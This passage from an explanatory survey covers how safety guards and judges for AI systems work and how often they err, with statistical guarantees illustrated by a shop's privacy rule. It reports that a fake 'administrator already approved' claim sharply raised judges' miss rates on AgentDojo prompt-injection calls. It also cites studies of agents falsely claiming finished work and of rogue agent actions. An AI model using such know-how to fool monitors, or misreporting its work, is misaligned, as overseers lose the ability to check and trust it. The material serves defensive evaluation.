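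Names have no fixed format, so personal-data detectors often include a small language model trained on texts in which people marked names and addresses. The model can recognize an unfamiliar surname from the words around it. The shop would still need its own records to tell whether a name belongs to the customer who is asking or someone else.

### Trained safety classifiers

A safety classifier learns from labeled examples of harmful and harmless text. Qwen3Guard, a family of open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, works this way. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model receives a conversation and a fixed list of harm categories. It returns one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category, such as violence or personal information.

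The developers trained the classifier on 1.19 million prompts and replies, some from people and some from language models. Chat models rarely write harmful replies, so the developers generated them with models that had not yet had safety training. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so the classifier would not learn to react to the word "make".

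Several Qwen models then voted on a label for each unlabeled text. These votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a set that people had labeled. F1 is the harmonic mean of *recall* (the share of harmful texts that a check catches) and *precision* (the share of its flags that are correct).

To assign the "controversial" label, the developers trained one classifier with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, then applied the label to texts that the two classified differently. They used this method because they had noticed that a classifier became more permissive when they doubled the share of safe examples in its training data. An operator can block controversial texts or let them through.

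The shop cannot give its privacy rule to a classifier of this type, because the categories are fixed. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 4 as not accepting user-defined categories. YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model trained on 2.8 million examples, does accept them. For most classifiers, adding a rule means collecting replies that break it and similar replies that don't, then retraining the classifier.

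*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's way of training a classifier without collecting the examples by hand. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates training examples from it, and the developers add variations and a lot of harmless text. When a rule changes, they generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

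*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that needs less computation. It judges each reply together with the request and works in two stages. The first stage is a *linear probe*. As the protected model writes, it computes many internal values for each token. The probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds the results to get a harm score. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

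If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives −3, which suggests none. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35, or −0.25. With a blocking threshold of zero, the reply would go through.

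Anthropic ran the system for a month alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked. For every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system flagged about 500. Even if every flag was wrong, the system would have wrongly blocked about 0.05% of exchanges. The original system had flagged 0.38% of traffic, but Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older design and found that it flagged 0.073%. The new design therefore probably accounts for a small part of the improvement.

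The figures also apply only to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which seldom comes up in ordinary conversation. A guard for a more common subject would probably block more harmless text. The second classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it cannot correct the probe's misses.

Only Anthropic can use these classifiers, since it runs them around its own models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar classifier that anyone can download, but it checks users' requests, not the model's replies.

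### Models that read a written policy

The shop could also state its privacy rule in words:

> Block any reply that would let this customer identify another customer. A reply may mention "another customer" without further details.

A language model that reads this rule and the reply to Dana Reyes may well work out that very few people are both a nurse and two doors away. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this kind of task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A trained classifier instead has to infer the policy from examples.

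OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. During training, the model applied policies to texts and received a reward when its verdict matched that of human experts. An operator can edit the policy in much less time than it takes to retrain a classifier.

The main disadvantage is the computing power that the reasoning requires. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing. The reasoning also adds delay. The guards in *RealGuard* (2026) reach a verdict in 27 to 57 milliseconds without writing out any reasoning, 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than a comparable guard that does. The slower guard must therefore take roughly 0.3 to 0.9 seconds. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, while the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 120 billion.

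OpenAI reduces the cost by using small classifiers to select the texts that need closer attention. In some cases it also sends the user the reply while the check is still running, and intervenes afterwards if necessary. Sending the reply early would not suit the shop's privacy rule, because Reyes could read the sentence about the nurse before the check finished.

Policy-reading models still make many mistakes. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got every policy verdict right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The measure is strict, because a text counts as wrong if even one verdict is wrong. With five policies, for example, 86% accuracy on each would give about 47% on all five.

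OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's written reasoning also sometimes cites rules that are not in the policy, which may mislead an operator who reads it to find out why the model blocked a reply.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply unfamiliar policies. It paired each of 1,000 conversations, on subjects such as fraud, privacy and academic integrity, with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third had about 33 rules and used invented concepts, so that a model could not rely on what it had learned about safety in training. The model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke, about six on average.

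The researchers gave some models the whole policy at once, and then repeated the test with one rule at a time and only the relevant context. The table shows how often the list was exactly right:

| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
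| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Checking one rule at a time helped the smaller model greatly when rules had exceptions, but it requires a separate model run for every rule. *AdaGuard* (2026) aims for a similar benefit in a single run by prompting the guard to judge each numbered policy independently.

Many errors came from matching words while ignoring their context. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot as endorsing a statement that the chatbot had only quoted or denied. Models also applied exceptions because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply.

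The low scores partly reflect how demanding the test is. Language models also produced the answer key, by majority vote, and human experts agreed with a little over 90% of the answers they reviewed. Some of the answers they disagreed with are probably wrong, and a model that judges correctly can't get an exact match if even one answer in the key is wrong. The shop's privacy rule is also simpler than any of these policies.

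### Checks against source documents

A safety classifier usually doesn't check whether a statement is true. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of how language models spread false claims, tested ShieldGemma 27B, a Google safety classifier, on prompts asking for misinformation. It flagged 6% of the prompts in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo.

A *grounding check* compares a reply with documents that the operator trusts. Suppose the shop's assistant writes "You can return the lamp free of charge within 60 days", and the shop's returns page says "Returns are free for 30 days". The check has these steps:

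1. A model splits the reply into claims, here that returns are free and that the limit is 60 days.
2. A search finds the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. A judge compares each claim with those passages and labels it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. The guard blocks the reply if any claim lacks support.

The returns page supports the first claim and contradicts the second, so the guard blocks the reply. Developers can train the judge on pairs of passages and claims that people have labeled, or instruct a general language model to do the judging. If the shop extends its limit to 60 days, it only has to update the page.

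Errors can enter at each step. The search may miss the right passage, so the guard blocks a true statement, or the page it finds may be out of date. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* used a check of this kind and found that its error rates varied more between languages than between the countries the claims were about. The difference was greatest when the check labeled true statements false.

A grounding check also doesn't protect privacy. The shop's records confirm that the nurse returned a lamp on Monday, so the check would mark that sentence as supported.

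### Checking while the text streams

Chat applications usually show a reply as the model writes it. A guard that checks only the finished reply would make users wait for all of it, a delay of three seconds for a 200-token reply at 15 milliseconds per token.

An ordinary guard can check a reply as it is generated by running repeatedly on the unfinished text, but this repeats a lot of work. If the guard checks a 320-token reply after every 32 tokens and starts from the beginning each time, it processes 1,760 tokens in total. A streaming guard instead keeps its earlier calculations and adds a verdict for each new token. *NExT-Guard* (2026) states the usual rule for such guards, which is that a reply counts as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point.

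Under this rule, one odd token could stop a harmless reply. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard therefore triggers only when it flags two tokens in a row. Anthropic trained its probe with an average over 16 tokens, and in use the probe takes a running average of its scores.

Training data for a streaming guard is harder to produce, because people label whole replies but the guard needs to learn where the harm begins. Qwen Team estimated this point automatically by having several language models continue each harmful reply from every token. The team chose the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were harmful and a separate judge also rated the text so far as harmful. The judge was necessary because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

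Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe without labels for individual tokens. Suppose two replies begin with "Another customer". One continues "reported the same fault", and the other continues "two doors down from you, a nurse, returned the same model". With a standard training method, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm, although those words are harmless.

To prevent this, the researchers weighted each position by *e* raised to its score, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, even in the harmful reply. A high score anywhere in a harmless reply carries a heavy penalty, because at runtime it would block the rest of the text.

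Streaming reduces accuracy somewhat. On average, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored about two F1 points below the version that reads the complete text. Qwen Team also asked people to mark the first harmful sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. Harm was harder to locate in text where a model reasons before answering, and the guard detected it within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

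A guard may flag the right sentence but do so too late to keep the user from reading it. Suppose a reply first mentions a neighbor two doors down, then says the neighbor works night shifts at the hospital, and in its last sentence names a product the neighbor bought. Only that last sentence clearly breaks the privacy rule, and the guard may not detect the violation until the user has read the product's name.

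A guard makes the opposite error when it stops a reply whose ending would have made the beginning acceptable. An assistant might write "Some people wash this lamp under the tap. Never do this, because it can electrocute you." If the guard stops the reply after the first sentence, it cuts off the warning.

The shop can reduce both problems by holding back each sentence until the guard has checked it. This delays the display slightly, and it doesn't help when a violation depends on several sentences and the first have already been sent. To catch those violations, the guard has to check the complete reply before the customer receives any of it.

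### How often guards are wrong

Most published error rates come from companies that make guards. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compares 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialized guards and general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best systems of both types caught 93% to 96% of harmful requests and replies, with similarly low false-block rates. The specialized guards were about five times faster.

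These results probably reflect favorable conditions, because the researchers left out borderline requests. The test of replies also included only 300 harmless examples. By the rule of three, even a guard that allowed all 300 could have a false-block rate of up to about 1%.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports much higher miss rates for some well-known models. These are its results on a test set called Robust-clean, together with the median delay:

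| Guard | Parameters | Miss rate | False-block rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 32% | 9% | 21 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43% | 2% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 38% | 7% | 86 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 9% | 4% | 97 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 26% | 4% | 243 ms |

Scores vary between tests partly because the tests use different definitions of harm. A guard can do badly on a benchmark simply if its developers used another definition. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which can be counted as either unsafe or safe. On Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored an F1 of 91.4 when controversial texts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On a more permissive set from OpenAI, the scores were 68.8 and 81.3 respectively. Qwen Team's averages use the better-scoring setting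 for each set, an advantage the competing guards did not have.

Harmless text that sounds dangerous causes many false blocks. *Exstill* (2026), which also introduces its own guards, tested models on a set of such prompts. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of them, while the larger Exstill guard flagged 9.8%. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem partly to training data, which often contains too few harmless texts with alarming words.

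Accuracy can also fall sharply outside English. In Qwen Team's tests on translated replies, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic, while the largest Qwen3Guard model scored about 78 and 77. Qwen3Guard led Llama Guard 4 by an average of 31 points across four Chinese test sets, but by 18 points without Qwen Team's own set on politically sensitive topics, which follows a policy that Llama Guard was not built to enforce.

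*Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces a Polish classifier, found that multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of Polish prompts, even by the guards' own definitions of harm. A guard that flags almost nothing will have a low false-block rate, so *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, highlights the best false-block rates only among guards that catch at least half of the harmful texts.

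To compare guards fairly, a tester can set each one's threshold to give the same false-block rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, did this with four guards, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. At those thresholds, the guards caught 74% to 89% of 647 plainly worded harmful requests. Karne also found that guards catch a smaller share of the harmful requests the protected model would answer than of those it would refuse. All these tests use fixed sets of texts, and attackers who adapt to a particular guard will raise its miss rate further.

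### Agreement on repeated runs

A language model judge may give different verdicts on the same text. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using records of what AI agents had done. Five judges assessed each record three times with the same policy at temperature zero. The share of verdict pairs that disagreed ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini.

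The researchers then reworded the policy, and three people confirmed that each new version meant the same as the original. For some judges, this changed more verdicts than repetition alone. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy had the largest effect, changing an additional 9.1% of verdicts by DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge, had no additional changes on average. When the researchers made the policy more lenient, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were also responding to the policy's content. The shop should still retest its guard after any edit to the privacy rule, even one that only rearranges the text.

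Other studies found similar levels of disagreement. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the quality of two answers to each of 50 prompts, making each comparison ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 80% of the prompts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had admitted to leaving a review unfinished. It assessed 774 cases eight times each and reached the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were over whether an agent had falsely claimed to have finished or had only failed to mention the unfinished work.

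An operator can run a judge three times and take the majority verdict. If the judge wrongly blocks a certain reply in 2% of runs, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If it wrongly blocks a borderline reply in 30% of runs, the majority is still wrong about 22% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake on every run.

### One violation in a thousand replies

Suppose the shop's assistant writes a million replies, and 1,000 of them break the privacy rule. The guard has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%, which would be a good result in many of the tests above:

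| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that break the rule | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All replies | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The guard blocks 900 replies correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about one block in twelve is correct. This happens because permitted replies are so common that 1% of them far outnumber all the violations. In general, if *π* is the share of replies that break the rule, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then:

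share of blocks that are correct = *π*(1 − *m*) / [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*]

This effect usually doesn't show up in benchmark scores, because benchmarks contain a high proportion of harmful text. On a test with 1,000 violations and 1,000 permitted replies, the same guard would correctly block 900 replies and wrongly block 10, for an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.15 on the shop's million replies.

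The false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the blocks to be correct. The shop could lower that rate by raising the score at which the guard blocks a reply, but the guard would then miss more violations.

The shop could also have people review the blocked replies. At two minutes each, 10,890 replies would take 363 hours. A second guard could reduce that work by checking only the replies the first one blocked. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first guard's, the two together would correctly block 810 replies and wrongly block about 100. In practice, both guards would probably block some of the same harmless replies, such as those that mention a customer's neighbor with permission, so more than 100 wrong blocks would remain.

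## What guarantee can a fallible check give?

When an exact check isn't possible, an operator can still ask for a limit on the check's errors, such as a miss rate of at most 5%. Statistical methods can provide such limits, but they rely on assumptions about future replies. Meeting a strict limit may also mean blocking most permitted replies.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Suppose a judge rates each reply as high, medium or low risk, and the shop knows how often each rating occurs:

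| Rating | Share of violations | Share of permitted replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Medium | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

A guard that blocks only replies rated high misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted replies. If it also blocks replies rated medium, it misses 5% and wrongly blocks 20%. Blocking a random half of the medium replies makes both rates 12.5%. To miss nothing, the guard has to block every reply. The frontier is the curve showing the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate.

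No rule that uses only these ratings can get below the frontier. Blocking high-rated replies catches 16 percentage points of violations for every point of false blocks, while blocking medium-rated replies catches only one. A rule that passed some high-rated replies and blocked medium-rated ones could therefore always improve by blocking the high-rated replies instead. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933, and Ray applies it to guards and gates in *What Can Be Enforced?*. Changing the threshold only moves a guard along the frontier, and a wrapper that averages or reprocesses the same scores cannot get below it.

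New information can lower the curve, but only if the judge can use it. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents, and made two versions of each. The call was identical in both, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the call could not tell the versions apart. When the judge also saw the source, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the version from the untrusted source a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and a 0.5-billion-parameter model in none.

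A more capable judge can also extract more information from the same text. *StepShield* (2026) compares detectors of rogue behavior by agents. A pattern-based detector caught 86% of rogue cases but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. Flagging 78% of all cases at random would have caught about 78% of the rogue ones, so the detector did only slightly better than chance. A language model judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones.

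Researchers often summarize a judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random violation higher than a random permitted item. AUC does not give the false-block rate at a particular miss rate. Three judges in Ray's data had nearly the same AUC, about 0.81, but their ROC curves differed at low false-block rates, where most operators would want to work. A more useful requirement would be a false-block rate of at most 10% at a miss rate of 5%.

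### Errors over many steps

The formula for at least one failure in *n* requests also applies to the steps of an agent's task. Let *q* be the probability that a step is a violation, *b* the probability that the check misses a violation, and *H* the number of steps. If the steps are independent:

P(at least one missed violation) = 1 − (1 − *qb*)^*H*

If 10% of steps are violations and the check misses 5% of them, the chance of a missed violation is 0.5% per step. The chance of at least one missed violation is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, over 20 steps and about 39% over 100 steps. To keep that chance at 1% over 20 steps, the check could miss only about 0.5% of violations.

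False blocks accumulate in the same way. With a false-block rate of 1%, a task with 20 permitted steps has an 18% chance of at least one false block.

Real errors are often related. If a judge keeps misreading the same kind of refund, its misses will be concentrated in fewer tasks, so the share of tasks with at least one miss will be lower than the formula gives. The product *H* × *q* × *b*, here 10%, is an upper limit whether or not the errors are related. Both calculations assume that *q* stays the same when the check blocks an action, but a blocked agent may try another forbidden one, as some did in Ray's runs with a live gate.

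### How to set a threshold with a guarantee

The shop can only estimate a judge's error rates from examples. *Conformal risk control*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name, takes the uncertainty of a small sample into account. It works with any judge that produces a score, however inaccurate. For a guard, the steps are:

1. People collect *n* examples of violations.
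2. The judge gives each example a risk score.
3. The operator chooses a target *α*, the highest acceptable average miss rate.
4. The operator multiplies *n* + 1 by *α* and rounds down to a whole number *k*.
5. The *k*th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the guard blocks every reply that scores at least that high. If *k* is zero, it blocks everything.

With 99 violations and a target of 10%, *k* is 10. Assuming no ties, nine of the 99 violations score below the tenth-lowest score, so the guard would have missed them.

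The guarantee assumes that a new violation resembles the 99 examples, in the sense that all 100 could equally well have come in any order. The new violation's score is then equally likely to take any position in the ranking. The guard misses the violation only if its score is among the ten lowest of the 100, so the probability of a miss is 10%. This holds regardless of the judge's accuracy, but an inaccurate judge will need a low threshold that blocks many permitted replies. The method puts no limit on those false blocks.

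The limit also applies to the average over all the samples the operator might have collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to software that marks growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of the affected area. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the software missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many results must have exceeded 10%. Results vary more with smaller samples, and with the shop's 99 violations, the guard's true miss rate would usually be between 5% and 16%.

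Collecting the violations may be the hardest part. A 5% target requires at least 19 violations and a 1% target at least 99, because *k* is zero with fewer. If one reply in 1,000 breaks the privacy rule, reviewers would have to read about 19,000 random replies to find 19 violations. At two minutes per reply, that would take over 600 hours.

The shop could save time by writing artificial violations or using ones customers reported. But these may be more obvious than other violations. If every example contains a phone number, the threshold may be far too high to catch a reply that identifies a neighbor as a nurse, and the guarantee would not cover that reply.

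For an agent with many steps, Ray divides the target by the number of steps. A 10% target over 20 steps becomes 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 example violations. The operator can avoid needing so many by using whole tasks as examples and counting a task as a failure if the guard misses any violation in it. A 10% target would then require at least nine recorded tasks, but they have to resemble future tasks from beginning to end.

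The general proof also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the method can then start with a lenient setting and stop at the first one that meets the target. Lowering a guard's threshold meets this condition because it can only reduce misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some other procedures if they are stable, roughly meaning that one more example hardly changes the setting they choose.

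Judges that return only "allow" or "block" have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a search for a system prompt that passes as much harmless traffic as possible while having a miss rate that can be certified as below the target. Unlike thresholds, prompts have no natural order from lenient to strict. If the shop tries 100 prompts on the same examples, the best one may have scored well partly by chance, so the certificate has to account for the search.

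### Twenty-three judges and 132 instructions

Ray tested the method with 23 judges on 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals, all short instructions from AgentDojo. The attackers' goals counted as violations. Ray split the 132 instructions in half 500 times, each time using one half to set each judge's threshold and the other to measure errors.

At a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything because each half contained only 17 or 18 violations and the target requires 19. At 10%, the threshold was the lowest score that any violation in the first half had received. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the judge, the guard missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the margin of error reached 26.4%, so the test doesn't confirm that it met the target.

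The judges also had little to work with. They saw each instruction without the conversation or its source, and some attackers' goals look like ordinary requests when they stand alone. Ray got much better results with a set of 60 hand-picked tool calls. These are the averages for four Qwen 2.5 judges at a target of 10%:

| Parameters | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
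| 3 billion | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 3.8% | 4% |

All four judges met the target, but the smallest did so only by blocking everything. The set is too small to show that the 7-billion-parameter judge is as good as the largest one. Newer judges may meet the target with fewer false blocks.

An attacker can void the certificate by altering what the judge reads. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, miss rates at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

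### Predicting a violation before it happens

Conformal risk control sets a threshold for judging the current reply or action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability that an agent will break a rule later. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot walks out to fetch a package, it has not yet broken the rule, but the risk that it will has increased.

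ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination is a state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. In the runs used for one model, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on in the next state, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 17%. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

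Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. In the next step, it returns with probability 0.8, stays away within the limit with probability 0.1, and exceeds the limit with probability 0.1. Let *x* be the probability that it eventually exceeds the limit on this trip:

*x* = 0.1 + 0.1*x*
*x* = 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11

The probability of staying safe is therefore about 0.89. If the operator requires at least 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes by stopping the robot or adding a warning to the language model's prompt.

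Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

| Intervention | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

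Stopping the agent at the strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warning the agent instead allowed more unsafe runs but preserved most of the completed tasks, because the agent could change its plan. Looking up a risk that ProbGuard had calculated in advance took less than 50 milliseconds.

In a second experiment, ProbGuard monitored a driving simulator whose software combined neural networks with hand-written rules. It gave some warning before every violation in seven scenarios. With the required safety probability set to 0.3, the average warning ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and no safe drives were flagged. At 0.5, ProbGuard flagged 75% of safe drives. At 0.7, it gave the longest average warning, 38.66 seconds, but flagged every safe drive.

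The method has a formal guarantee if it learns from enough recorded runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs to keep the error in the predicted probability to at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. The household models need 530 to about 100,000 runs for a stronger version of the guarantee. The experiments used only 30 runs per task or scenario, so the formal guarantee does not cover their results. Dantas and colleagues cite the finding that warnings reduced unsafe household runs by 65%, but they rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low because each claim rests on one or two narrow studies.

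Even with enough runs, the guarantee depends on the chosen facts including everything that affects what happens next. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after an interruption, but the states do not record interruptions, the predictions will be wrong. In the shop, ProbGuard could learn which sequences of lookups and refunds tend to end in a violation of the cap rule. It could not determine by itself whether a reply reveals a neighbor's identity, because a judge would first have to turn that question into a yes-or-no fact.

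### Limiting the probability of off-topic text

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee for assistants that should discuss only certain topics, and it holds for every possible prompt, including attacks. Its method, VALID, compares the main model with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted topics, so it needs no judge. The guide model never receives the user's prompt, so an attacker cannot influence it directly.

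VALID works as follows:

1. The main model writes a reply *y* to the prompt *x*.
2. The software calculates *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability that the main model writes this reply to this prompt, and *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide writes it with no prompt.
3. It accepts the reply if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) times *G*(*y*), where *N* is the number of tokens and the operator chooses *k*.
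4. Otherwise the main model tries again. After *T* rejected attempts, the system declines to answer.

The acceptance rule leads directly to the guarantee. An accepted reply has a probability of at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*) in any one attempt, and there are at most *T* attempts. For every prompt *x*:

P(system writes *y*) ≤ *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose the shop uses such a system with *k* = 3 and one attempt, so the main model's probability can average up to 8 times the guide's for each token. Someone asks for help with tax fraud, using a prompt that makes the main model willing to answer. For two replies of 20 tokens, the calculation might be:

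| | Reply about a lamp | Reply about tax fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability per token | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Ratio per token | 4 | 400 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
| Limit for any prompt | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴² |

An attacker could get the tax reply accepted only with a prompt that made the main model extremely unlikely to write it.

In a test on medical questions, the main model was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. When the researchers set *k* so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic test answers had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. To get the limit below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic test answer, the system had to reject 15% of on-topic answers. On PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at this setting, and to 47.7% at a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

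These limits apply to each individual text, not to off-topic text as a whole. If there are a million possible off-topic replies and each has a limit of 10⁻⁵, the limits add up to 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a useful total, because nobody can list all the off-topic texts, so they check the limit on a sample.

They nevertheless suggest that a limit of roughly 10⁻⁹ could keep off-topic replies from a test set to about one a year for a service with 10 requests a second. That is right for a single text, but with 1,000 texts in the set, the same limit would allow about 300 a year.

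*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a proven lower bound on the total probability of harmful output, but only for one given prompt at a time. The method searches the possible continuations for those most likely to become harmful. The bound can show that a model is too dangerous for a given prompt, but not that it is safe.

VALID is also unsuitable for most of the shop's rules. The sentence about the nurse is ordinary shop correspondence, so the guide might well assign it a high probability. The guide may also fail to distinguish a statement from its opposite. It does not receive the prompt either, so a tax assistant could get away with answering "Once a year" to a question about how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the text the guide checks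 would include the word "shower".

### What a credible claim must state

A guard's developer could describe any of these methods as providing a guarantee, although they limit different things:

| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | The average miss rate | New violations resemble the labeled examples |
| ProbGuard, with enough recorded runs | The error in a predicted risk | The next state depends only on the current one |
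| Domain certification | The probability of each individual text | Always for a given text, but researchers have checked only samples of off-topic text |

Amer and colleagues recommend that any assurance separate proven claims from measured results. It should name the policy and the outputs or actions it covers, and identify who can respond if its assumptions are wrong. It should also describe what the guard wrongly withholds, because a blocked reply may have contained a useful warning.

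Ray adds that developers should report the miss and false-block rates at the threshold they use, the source of the labeled examples, and the attacks they considered. If the guard meets its target only by blocking everything, they should say so. For agents, they should also report whether the agent can detect that the check blocked an action, since this may change what it does next.

For the shop's privacy rule, a credible claim might read:

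> This guard blocks replies that would let a customer identify another customer. We set its threshold using 39 violations that reviewers found in 40,000 randomly chosen replies from March to May. For similar replies, a threshold set this way misses at most 10% of violations on average over repeated samples. The guard wrongly blocked 4% of the permitted replies we reviewed. We have not tested it against customers who try to manipulate the assistant or the judge.

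The claim includes the policy, both error rates, the population and the limits of what the shop knows about attackers. If the shop began selling medical equipment in June, customers' messages would probably contain different personal details, and the shop would need new examples before it could repeat the claim.

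## What can be enforced exactly when a model acts through tools?

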